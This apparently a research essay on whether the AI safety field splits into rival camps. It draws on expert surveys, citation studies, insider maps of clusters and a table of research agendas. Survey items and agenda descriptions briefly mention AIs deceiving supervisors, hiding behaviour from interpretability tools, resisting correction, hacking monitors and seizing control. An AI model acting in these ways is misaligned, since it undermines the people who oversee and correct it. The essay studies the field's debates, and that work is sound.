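A bigger obstacle is that negative references may be rare. Lamers and colleagues mention earlier work on an immunology journal in which only about 2% of references were negative. If AI safety were similar, 700 papers with forty references each would contain about 560 negative ones. Many of these would concern technical details, such as whether an experiment used the right baseline, rather than rival diagnoses. Essays and forum posts should contain more open disagreement, so leaving them out would be especially damaging here.

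No 2026 study appears to have applied this design to the camps within technical AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study comes closest, but they recorded attitudes to risks and remedies, not to named opponents, and only for papers that dealt with the divide between safety and ethics.

Many people with strong views about the future of AI publish only narrow technical results. Even a good citation study would therefore miss some disagreements, and researchers would have to ask these people what they think.

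## Counting by opinion: surveys of researchers

A survey can reveal camps only if the same people answer several questions. Suppose researchers rate the statements "Improving present methods will keep much more capable systems safe" and "The field needs more testing and less theory" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If the field has two camps, a person's answer to one statement will predict their answer to the other well, and few people will be between the camps.

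### Why a split on one question isn't a camp

The usual measure of how far two sets of answers go together is the correlation, *r*:

*r* = average of (*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are one person's two answers, and the average is over everybody. The correlation *r* is close to 1 if people who score high on one question also score high on the other, and close to zero if the answers are unrelated.

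Analysts can use kurtosis to check whether anyone is in the middle, which correlation doesn't show. Kurtosis describes the shape of the answers to a single question. It is zero for a bell curve and falls to −2 when half the people give one answer and half give another. The table applies both measures to three invented fields of eight researchers each.

| Field | Answers to the two statements | Correlation | Kurtosis |
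|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | Four people answer 1 and 1, four answer 5 and 5 | 1 | −2 |
| Coin flips | Two people each answer 1 and 1, 1 and 5, 5 and 1, 5 and 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Spectrum | One person answers 1 and 1, two answer 2 and 2, two answer 3 and 3, two answer 4 and 4, one answers 5 and 5 | 1 | −1 |

The coin-flip field comes from a thought experiment by DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* They imagined people who take an extreme position on every issue but choose which extreme by flipping a coin. Opinion on each issue would be as divided as possible, but two people who agreed on one issue would be as likely to disagree as to agree on the next. Nobody could organise a lasting group around more than one issue, so DiMaggio and colleagues expected gridlock but not civil strife.

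*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. They split almost exactly in half on whether human-level AI should be a priority for the field, whether language models can understand language, and whether some problems require explicit representations of linguistic structure. The percentages for each question don't show whether the same two camps disagreed all three times or the field contains all eight combinations of answers.

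Kurtosis is also less useful for finding more than two camps. Three equal groups at 1, 3 and 5 give a kurtosis of −1.5, while people spread evenly over all five answers give −1.3. To test for three to six camps, researchers therefore have to look at the whole pattern of survey answers.

### Two worldviews among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to this kind of analysis. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Field based the statements on common objections that a language model had extracted from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

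Field calculated the correlations between the answers and drew a network that linked statements with a correlation of at least 0.25. From this and other results, Field concluded that experts have two worldviews:

- In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated.
- In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

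The network groups statements rather than people, so these two groups may not be camps of experts, even though each has a diagnosis that the other rejects. If people who agree with the tool statements tend to disagree with the agent statements, the two groups could be opposite ends of a spectrum, with most experts somewhere between them.

According to Field, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. The statements belong to opposite worldviews, but someone can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and still worth working on.

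The spread of answers is also modest. Two equal camps answering 1 and 5 would produce a standard deviation of 2, but the standard deviation for the statement that risks are overstated was 1.19, almost the same as in the invented spectrum (1.22). Two camps with milder views, mostly answering 2 or 4, could produce a similar figure, so only the full distribution could show whether there are two camps. The links in the network can also be weak. With a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

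Even if the split is real, it describes AI experts in general. Only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme on which Field did the study. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. They were close to one end of the split, giving "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average rating of 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. The two worldviews may therefore separate safety researchers from many other AI experts without dividing the safety researchers themselves.

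Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (*r* = −0.23). But the causation could run the other way, since people already worried have more reason to read about safety.

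The explanation matters, since a camp that exists only because its members haven't read the other side's arguments should shrink when they do. Field gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. Field takes this as evidence that worldviews are robust, but the evidence is weak because only 87 people got past the reading and a few pages give little exposure to any argument.

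### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the largest of these surveys to focus on alignment researchers, from spring 2024. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good.) About 125 alignment researchers rated how promising they found various research directions, which AE Studio took from the headings of the 2023 Shallow Review, and predicted how the community as a whole would rate them.

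Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest. Attempts to control a model's behaviour, such as removing deception or making its goals more robust, ranked next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. Theoretical work ranked last. The respondents predicted this order accurately.

Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). They also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. These results are now dated, since the systems respondents had in mind are more than two years old.

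A ranking of research agendas can be easy to predict whether alignment researchers share priorities or are split into a dominant camp and a dissenting minority. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers rate evaluations very promising (+2) and theory somewhat unpromising (−1), while the other 20 swap the two ratings. The averages are 1.4 for evaluations and −0.4 for theory. Everyone can predict that evaluations will rank higher, including the 20 who think the majority is wrong. A field without camps, in which individual ratings vary around the same two averages, would produce the same ranking.

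Collins would expect rivals to be good at such predictions, because they have to know each other's positions to argue. The result is good evidence that alignment researchers pay attention to each other, and so might share an attention space, but it doesn't show how many positions that space contains.

The same respondents were much worse at predicting some other opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They also thought the community saw alignment research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, though most of them disagreed. One possible reason is that papers, jobs and grants show which research directions are popular, whereas opinions about timelines are less visible. Michael and colleagues found similar mistakes in NLP, where researchers greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that larger models would solve practically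 any important problem. A researcher's impression of the camps in a field could be wrong in the same way.

There is some evidence that the popular directions were also attracting newcomers. In a comment on the survey, a representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, wrote that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had similar priorities, with theory again last. If that continued, theorists would find it harder to recruit successors. Shared priorities still wouldn't make the majority a school, since someone can prefer evaluations to theory because evaluations offer more jobs.

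To tell a dominant camp from a single community, we would need to know whether the people who rated theory highly also rated evaluations poorly, and whether their answers about timelines and a pause differed from others'. AE Studio focused on averages, predictions and how personality relates to opinion, but it published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could calculate these correlations.

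Anyone using AE Studio's survey would have to allow for its sample. AE Studio recruited almost all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and most were under 30. One critic, who had abandoned the questionnaire because it was too long, suspected that it had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work, that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and that their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

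The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) isn't on that list, although respondents didn't have to name their employer. It is also missing from *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Many interviewees criticised the institute, which is one of the groups most likely to disagree with everybody else, and it had no chance to answer. Even without MIRI, the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven people broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight can't be assigned to either side, because not every topic came up in every interview.

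### More recent surveys ask different questions

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts about the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research. An area counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The experts favoured practical work on evaluating and monitoring models, and they also agreed most about these areas. They disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms, including hardware security.

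This ranking resembles the 2024 one, but "theory" means something different here. The theoretical areas near the bottom include the mathematics of how neural networks learn, which has little to do with agent foundations.

The survey's design suits funders who want expert advice on each area, but it makes camps almost impossible to find. O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew well. They received 546 assessments, about five per area, and the top-ranked area's perfect score for importance came from three people. If the experts had picked areas at random, an average of about 0.5 people would have rated both areas in a pair. The real figure is higher for pairs in the same category, because people chose categories first, but analysts can't correlate opinions about interpretability with opinions about hardware security if hardly anyone rated both. Experts who think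 a whole line of research is hopeless may also have no reason to rate it.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, tried to measure controversy more directly. It ran one set of polls in June 2026. In July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited readers of the EA Forum to vote on another set, which a panel of 14 researchers had already answered. The readers cast 1,444 votes on fifteen statements, on a scale from −5 to +5.

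Respondents disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, and CaML describes the votes as forming "two opposing camps". The standard deviation was 3.1. Equal groups at the two extremes would give 5, and an even spread over the eleven points would give 3.2, so this figure alone is not evidence of a gap in the middle. The chart of the votes may show a gap, but that would still be a split on only one question. Some of the disagreement may also be about what "neglected" means. CaML noticed that people who agreed tended to compare the attention non-human suffering receives with its moral importance, while those who disagreed tended to compare that attention with what the general public thinks.

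The panel does not represent alignment researchers well. Howie Lempel, a commenter on the results, counted about five of its fourteen members as working mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more as having a particular focus on suffering. This probably explains the largest difference between the panel and the forum's readers. The panel leaned towards the view that, at the margin, reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale is more important than reducing existential risk (+1.2), while the readers leaned the other way (−1.2).

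One poll did concern a technical question that might divide alignment researchers. Of the forum's readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average answer was almost neutral (+0.4), but individual answers varied widely, and some members said it would depend on how much pressure training put on a model to hide things. People who disagree about this could expect very different things from interpretability research. But CaML analysed only the average and spread of each poll, so its results don't show whether people who disagreed on this question also disagreed on others.

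In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered questions about strategy and agreed to let the organisers publish the results. Many of them lead AI safety organisations or are well-known thinkers in the field. Their estimates of the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25.

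The summit survey also found that people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This pattern could mark out camps, since it links a belief about the world to a view of what to do, but it could equally be a spectrum that the analysts cut at 2032. Some participants had read influential memos before answering. The organisers had also invited people partly because they shared certain views, so other groups within AI safety may be missing or have only a few representatives.

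### A survey that could count camps

None of these surveys asked a broad sample of alignment researchers the same questions about how they diagnose the problem and then tested whether the researchers, rather than the statements, fall into groups. No other published survey appears to have done this.

Since 2011, a panel of leading American economists has answered questions about policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for schools of thought in the answers to the first 80 questions. They tried several clustering methods and found no camps, only three or four individuals who differed from the rest and from one another. They concluded that the panel broadly agreed, with some idiosyncratic disagreement.

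Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, analysed a longer run of the same survey with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of questions on which people differ most consistently and scores each person on it. The main combination ran from support for free markets to support for government intervention. It accounted for only 10–12% of the variation, but 1,000 random rearrangements of the data never produced a figure as high. Economists who took part in both halves of the survey got similar scores each time (*r* = 0.85).

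The economists' disagreements therefore weren't random, but a sizable group was in the middle. Van Gunten and colleagues rejected the idea of separate factions, so they too would give no number of camps. In a field like the invented spectrum, principal components analysis would find opinions that go together, but clustering would find no gaps between groups of people. Alignment researchers could also have real and lasting disagreements that no whole number of camps describes.

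A survey of alignment researchers could borrow most of this design. It would start from a list of everyone who had recently published a certain amount of safety research, including essays and forum posts. Michael and colleagues defined their target group by a similar rule, at least two papers in three years at the main NLP venues, so they could estimate that they had reached about 5% of that group. The organisers of an alignment survey could also use the list to see which groups weren't responding and approach them again.

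Everyone would answer the same twenty or thirty questions. Most would be about claims that could separate camps, such as whether improving present methods will be enough, whether a model that behaves well in tests can be trusted when it is more capable, and whether the field needs a new theory of intelligence. The organisers would need people from several supposed camps to help choose the questions, because a survey can make a field look more united than it is by leaving out what people argue about. On 30% of the questions in the economists' survey, nobody took the opposite side from the most common answer.

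Surveys should offer both a neutral option and a separate "don't know". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral answer to make people choose a side, which is reasonable for measuring the balance of opinion but makes it harder to see who is in the middle. In CaML, a vote of zero could mean either a considered view or no view.

The analysts would first check whether the answers were more closely connected than in shuffled data. If so, they would compare models with one, two, three or more groups. Latent class analysis does this by assuming that each group has its own typical answers and estimating how likely each person is to belong to each group. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applied it to 5,255 members of the public and found four classes, from "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) to "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%). Judging by these names, some classes may differ mainly in how worried people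 are, and the method can divide a continuous range into separate classes. The analysts would therefore also need a model that places everyone along a continuous line, and should count camps only if separate groups predicted new answers better.

It would also help to ask researchers which agendas they work on and whose approach they think is mistaken. If people who share a diagnosis work on many different agendas, that would support the idea that agendas form alliances around a few positions. If members of two groups name each other as opponents, both groups meet one of the criteria for a school. Repeating the survey every few years would show whether newcomers join the same groups.

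Small camps would be the hardest to count. In a sample of 125, a camp with 4% of the field would have five members, and a statistical model could easily classify them as unusual individuals, like the three or four economists who stood apart from their colleagues. Because Collins counts schools regardless of size, the organisers would have to invite extra people from small groups that might be camps, then correct for this when estimating each group's share of the field.

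## The camps that insiders name, and how agendas map onto them

Until researchers run such a survey, the most detailed descriptions of the camps come from insiders. They know about hiring decisions, private arguments and old grudges that never appear in a paper. They also have friends and opponents in the field, which can affect how they define the camps.

### Ngo's five clusters

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. He wrote *Five clusters of alignment researchers* and *What just happened*, the retrospective in which he calls for the field to produce a new science. The clusters post probably dates from about 2023, since it names the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who only began working on AI safety in mid-2022.

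| Cluster | View of the risk | Kind of work | Central members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catastrophe is very likely, because advanced AIs will tend to seek power and conceal their aims | Very different from ordinary machine learning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |
| Structural risk | Catastrophe is more likely than not, mainly because of systemic problems and interactions between many AIs | Fairly close to ordinary machine learning, but more speculative | Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger, Andrew Critch |
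| Constellation | The outlook is better than the first two clusters think, and the main danger is AIs that seek power | More conceptual than ordinary machine learning | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky |
| Prosaic | Very capable AI may arrive soon, and theoretical arguments about it deserve scepticism | Experiments on machine-learning systems | Dario Amodei, Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever |
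| Mainstream | Misuse is usually a bigger worry than misalignment | Research that should be useful whichever threat turns out to be real | Scott Aaronson, David Bau |

Constellation is a coworking space. "Prosaic" comes from Christiano, who used "prosaic AGI" to mean advanced AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

Ngo's gut feeling is that the clusters are all roughly the same size, which would make their effective number five. But the clusters can overlap, because Ngo distinguishes the MIRI and structural risk clusters mainly by why they expect a catastrophe and the mainstream cluster mainly by its methods. Someone who fears the interactions of many AIs and prefers experiments to theory could belong to two or three of them.

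Several of the central members have changed jobs since. *A guide to the AI tribes*, which Michel Justen wrote around the end of 2025, describes Christiano as head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and reports that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amodei runs Anthropic and Leike works there too, so the company has employed central members of both the Constellation and the prosaic clusters. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, another AI company.

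The structural risk cluster is harder to find in recent lists of research. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the 2025 online table of agendas, lists Critch under tools for aligning multiple AIs, Krueger under activation engineering (changing a model's internal numbers to steer its output), and Hendrycks as an adviser to the AI company xAI. The three may still agree about the risk, but the list doesn't show whether they do. Bau and Shlegeris are easier to place, since Bau is listed under the reverse engineering of models and Shlegeris under control.

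### Four maps compared

aog, in *aog's Shortform*, offers a simpler map with two influential "scenes". The first includes MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group Pause AI, and its members mostly think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The second includes Constellation, Redwood Research, the evaluation organisation METR and Anthropic. Its members work on practical safety techniques, often with AI companies, and try to make the best of the way AI is already developing.

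Justen is more interested in politics. He counts a group as a tribe if its members see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel some camaraderie and have common institutions such as events or funders. A tribe by this definition doesn't need opponents or successors. Justen treats AI safety as one tribe but describes a lasting disagreement within it between the circles around Yudkowsky and around Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

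Ngo divided the field differently again in 2026. *What just happened* groups much of the work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as "pragmatic alignment", and contrasts it with MIRI's research and with the movement to pause or stop AI.

| Group | *Five clusters of alignment researchers* | aog | Justen | *What just happened* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and its allies | Yes | Yes, with Pause AI | Yes, as one side of AI safety | Yes |
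| Constellation and Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes, with Anthropic | Yes, as the other side | Part of pragmatic alignment |
| Prosaic researchers at AI companies | Yes | With Constellation | No, but the two sides argue about Anthropic | Part of pragmatic alignment |
| Pause or stop movement | No | With MIRI | No | Yes |
| Structural risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mainstream or academic researchers | Yes | No | No, because they lack a shared ideology | No |
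| Ethics and bias, the Tech Right, the MAGA base | No | No | Yes | No |
| Main basis for the division | Expected risk and method | Expected risk and strategy | Beliefs, institutions and policy | Method and attitude to AI companies |

All four maps separate MIRI from people who are more willing to work with existing methods and companies. Structural risk and the mainstream cluster each appear on only one map.

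This agreement is weaker evidence because the maps are not independent. Ngo drew two of them, and all three writers know the same small community. Justen also discloses working for a journalism organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. The Twitter groups in *AI discourse analyzed* give some outside support, since they include both a pragmatic safety establishment and people who want a moratorium.

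Even Ngo doesn't always define the MIRI camp the same way. In an EA Forum comment, Ngo treats MIRI and Pause AI as two clusters, each with its own leading critics of the consensus, whereas aog groups them together.

### Ngo's two axes for research

The maps group people and the catalogues group work, so the two are easier to compare with a description of research that doesn't depend on who does it. Ngo proposes one in *Defining alignment research*, which was online by August 2024.

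His first axis is what researchers are trying to understand. Engineers mainly want to make something work. Behaviourist scientists look for patterns in what a system does and study how training affects those patterns. Cognitivist scientists study the internal processes that produce the behaviour.

Ngo takes the last two terms from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists thought psychologists should study only outward behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses to stimuli couldn't explain how people deal with so many sentences they have never heard. Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. He expects that as models behave consistently across more tasks, researchers will find it harder to predict their behaviour without knowing what goes on inside them.

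The second axis runs from average-case work, which improves a system's usual performance, through "pessimistic" work to worst-case work, which addresses rare failures, especially those that occur when a model predicts they will go undetected.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
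| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo reserves "alignment research" for work near the bottom right corner and "capabilities research" for work near the top left. He wants more researchers to move towards the bottom right, so this table also reflects his own view in the debate. He accepts that the exact position of each subfield is "inherently subjective".

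A reviewer of the post prefers different axes. One separates "fragile" methods, which are good enough if people can fix a system after each failure, from "robust" methods, which are needed if even one failure is unacceptable. Another separates research on the AI alone from research that also covers the humans whose preferences the AI should follow, who may be confused about what they want. The other two separate explanations of underlying mechanisms from descriptions of surface regularities, and precise statements from vague ones. With two positions on each axis, there are sixteen possible kinds of research, compared with Ngo's nine. Neither figure is an estimate of the number of camps, because some combinations may have no supporters and a single camp may do several kinds of work.

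### Eight agendas and the camps behind them

The next table places eight agendas on both systems. The target cases are the Arb Research compilers' guesses about the difficulty of alignment. The fourth column uses the closest of Ngo's nine examples. The last two columns are inferences, one from comparing each agenda's aim with davidad's thirteen "orthodox" problems, and the other from comparing the people and funders in the agenda table with Ngo's five clusters.

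| Agenda | How it is supposed to help | Target case | Ngo's axes | Closest orthodox problem | Clusters involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Supplies a theory of agency on which to base plans for aligning superintelligence | Worst | Cognitivist, worst | AIs have reasons to resist correction | MIRI |
| Control | Gets useful work from AIs that may be trying to cause harm | Worst | Behaviourist, worst | AIs can hack software that monitors them | Constellation, prosaic |
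| Debate | Lets people judge work they couldn't check alone | Worst | Behaviourist, pessimistic | AIs can fool human supervisors | Constellation, prosaic |
| Reverse engineering | Explains how the parts of a model produce its answers | Worst | Cognitivist, pessimistic | AIs can fool human supervisors | Prosaic, mainstream |
| Monitoring concepts | Watches for internal signs of things like deception | Pessimistic | Cognitivist, average | AIs can fool human supervisors | Prosaic, mainstream |
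| Iterative alignment after pretraining | Adjusts behaviour through further training | Average | Engineering, pessimistic | Human values are hard to specify | Prosaic |
| Safeguards | Block attacks and harmful answers during use | Average | Engineering, worst | AIs can hack software that monitors them | Prosaic |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit situations with several AIs | Not given | Not placed | No close match | Structural risk |

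Ngo and the compilers use the same three labels for the "case", but they agree on only two of the seven agendas that both classify, mostly because they mean different things by the labels. Ngo treats defences against attacks as worst-case work because an attacker looks for the one unusual request that gets through. The compilers label these defences average-case, probably because safeguards are useful even if alignment is fairly easy. Readers therefore can't infer a researcher's camp from either label.

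The davidad problems do not separate the camps much better. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 29 agendas that address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and 26 that address AIs that can fool their supervisors. Researchers from any camp can study both problems in today's models.

Other problems on the list come from a more distinctive view. Three concern "pivotal processes", actions large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. This idea is close to the "pivotal act" that MIRI was planning for by 2016. One agenda addresses the danger that such a process would itself need dangerous abilities, four address how to make it fair, and none addresses the likelihood that the plan would be too complicated for people to understand. So the work is concentrated on problems that several camps recognise, even though the list describes one particular view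 of the field.

Reverse engineering is an agenda that different camps share. Its contributors include Bau, from the mainstream cluster, and Anthropic, where the prosaic cluster has its most prominent members. Ngo, who is critical of most alignment research, praises the early work of Chris Olah's interpretability team at Anthropic. These people can value the same result for different reasons, as basic science, a tool for checking products or the beginning of a theory of minds.

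Agent foundations comes closest to belonging to a single camp. MIRI did much to create agent foundations, and its supporters generally doubt that current methods will be enough. But working on the agenda doesn't prove that someone shares this doubt. In a comment on *What just happened*, an early contributor calls the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and sees little connection between it and aligning the AIs that companies are now developing.

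A new organisation, Resolution, brings several theoretical agendas together. The agenda table lists Geoffrey Irving under asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would work with enough data and computing power. It lists Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet under learning dynamics, the study of how a model's structure changes during training. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says all three spoke to him before Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations. He credits Resolution with taking seriously the idea that there are deep theories of intelligence to discover. Researchers from separate agendas are therefore gathering around one position, and alliances like this could explain how the field can have many agendas but few schools.

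### What the main camps disagree about

Christiano's original argument for prosaic alignment had opponents on two sides. Some thought it was too early to do useful work because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. Others, including people at MIRI, thought aligning an AI built without new insights was probably infeasible. According to Ngo, Christiano was looking for a path between two positions that could each justify building advanced AI oneself, either to study it or to make a safer kind. Collins would see this as a third position defined by rejecting two others.

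In Ngo's account, it didn't stay separate for long. Christiano joined OpenAI, where colleagues were building many of the same systems for other reasons, and people took his success in predicting the course of AI as support for the company's strategy. Since then, people have mostly argued about what such work achieved.

One dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Christiano, Irving and Leike saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Ngo thinks researchers rarely went on to the next step, while RLHF helped turn language models into popular products.

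Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo counters with OpenAI's earlier finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. The finding is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't settle Christiano's claim, which is about how the public would have reacted to a chatbot trained without RLHF.

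They also disagree about overhangs, meaning unused potential, such as computing power that developers could suddenly put to work on AI. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then make faster, more abrupt progress when they discovered their mistake. On this view, some progress now makes later progress slower and safer.

Ngo objects that safety researchers have used similar reasoning to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding. The reasoning only works if some other input stays scarce enough to hold progress back, so it fails if researchers use it to justify speeding up every input. This is a strong objection to how the community as a whole used the argument, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about any particular overhang.

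A deeper disagreement is whether a theory of intelligence is possible. One commenter on *What just happened* expects intelligence to be too complicated for anything like the theories of physics, and thinks studying human intelligence more closely would be more relevant. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. But his examples are all successes, so they show that a simple theory can come as a surprise, not how often the search for one succeeds.

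The two sides also judge Anthropic differently. According to Justen, people close to Yudkowsky often call the company hypocritical because it builds a technology that it describes as dangerous. People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious developer that can study the most capable models, press competitors to adopt safety commitments, and warn governments if something goes wrong. Justen writes of "open wounds" and persistent online attacks between the camps.

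The rivalry also involves money. Open Philanthropy has spent more than $530 million on the risks of advanced AI, so its view of which approaches are promising has affected who could work in the field. One commenter blames Open Philanthropy for supporting OpenAI and credits MIRI with at least not making the situation much worse. Another points out that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo questions whether MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and adds that a plan whose first step was to understand agency would at least have failed gracefully.

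### Reasons to treat the camps as loose labels

Ngo asks readers not to exaggerate the differences between the five clusters, which agree about many things. Justen similarly warns that opinions vary widely within each tribe, so knowing somebody's tribe isn't enough to know exactly what that person believes.

The careers of prominent researchers support these warnings. Christiano wrote several papers on agent foundations before becoming the main advocate of the prosaic approach. Karnofsky sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, but Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, made AI risk an official funding area in 2016. Irving helped persuade DeepMind to build large language models, and by 2026 he was recruiting people to look for principled theories at Resolution. Each may have changed his mind, or his positions may have been compatible all along.

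Resolution also shows that people who want the same kind of research may not end up in the same organisation. It withdrew its offer to Ngo because of political opinions he had expressed in public. It feared they would make it harder to hire other researchers, and in Ngo's account, Irving was particularly concerned about academics new to alignment. Ngo also worries about Resolution's plan to automate alignment research, because an AI that could do this would probably also be good at making AI more capable. A map that puts everyone who wants a theory of intelligence into one camp would hide that disagreement.

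"Pragmatic alignment" is also a problematic label. Ngo defines it partly by a fault, an unwillingness to criticise people who misuse arguments about good consequences, and few people would describe themselves that way. The label also covers both researchers who see present methods as a way of buying time and others who expect those methods to solve most of the problem. Critics tend to see their opponents as more united than they are. One of Ngo's commenters suggests that much of what he describes has a simpler explanation, which is that making AI more capable was easier than aligning it. If that is right, some people in this camp are grouped together more because of how things turned out than because of what they believe.

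These points count against treating the clusters as groups with fixed members, but the disagreements remain. Christiano has defended research that Yudkowsky considers useless or harmful, and that would still be true if both changed jobs.

### Whether to build advanced AI at all

The pause or stop movement is about whether to keep developing AI, which is a separate question from the technical camps' dispute over how to align it. Someone can think current methods are hopeless yet doubt that a pause is possible, or support a pause to give those methods more time. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, for example, leaned towards both a slowdown and practical research on present models.

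A camp's founder can change their views too. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity (the point when technology begins to improve itself beyond human control) as soon as possible. A few years later he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, and he now wants to stop AI development.

Most of Justen's tribes are part of this political argument. The Tech Right wants faster development with little regulation, while the MAGA base distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and traditional values. A third tribe grew out of research on ethics and bias and now opposes much of the AI industry. In July 2025, Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren both opposed a measure to penalise American states that regulated AI, and it failed by 99 votes to one. We can't infer from an alliance like this how its members think a model works or what they think could make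 it safe.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out another position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will largely determine its effects. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the case for the status quo. They want institutional reform, and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

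Kapoor and Narayanan had made an earlier version of the case in 2025, when they described AI as a "normal technology". Justen didn't count their supporters as a tribe, because nobody was holding conferences, lobbying or spending millions to promote the view. But Justen also mentions that other people had begun to define their own views by comparison with it. Collins would probably give that more weight, since a position can occupy attention space before it has any institutions. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, even wrote an article with Kapoor and Narayanan about where they agreed and disagreed.

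It still isn't a camp about technical alignment, because someone could accept everything in the 2026 essay and support either agent foundations or iterative training. Arb Research leaves out work on resilience, so its list of agendas would hardly change however many people adopted the position.

### Which camps are schools?

Three groups appear in more than one map: MIRI, the people Ngo now calls pragmatic, and the movement to pause or stop AI. The next table applies the five criteria for a school to each.

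| Criterion | MIRI | Pragmatic alignment | Pause or stop movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that rivals deny | Pass | Pass | Pass, but the claim is about policy |
| Named opponents | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exclusive membership | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Teachers and recruits | Unclear | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Survival when the method changes | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |

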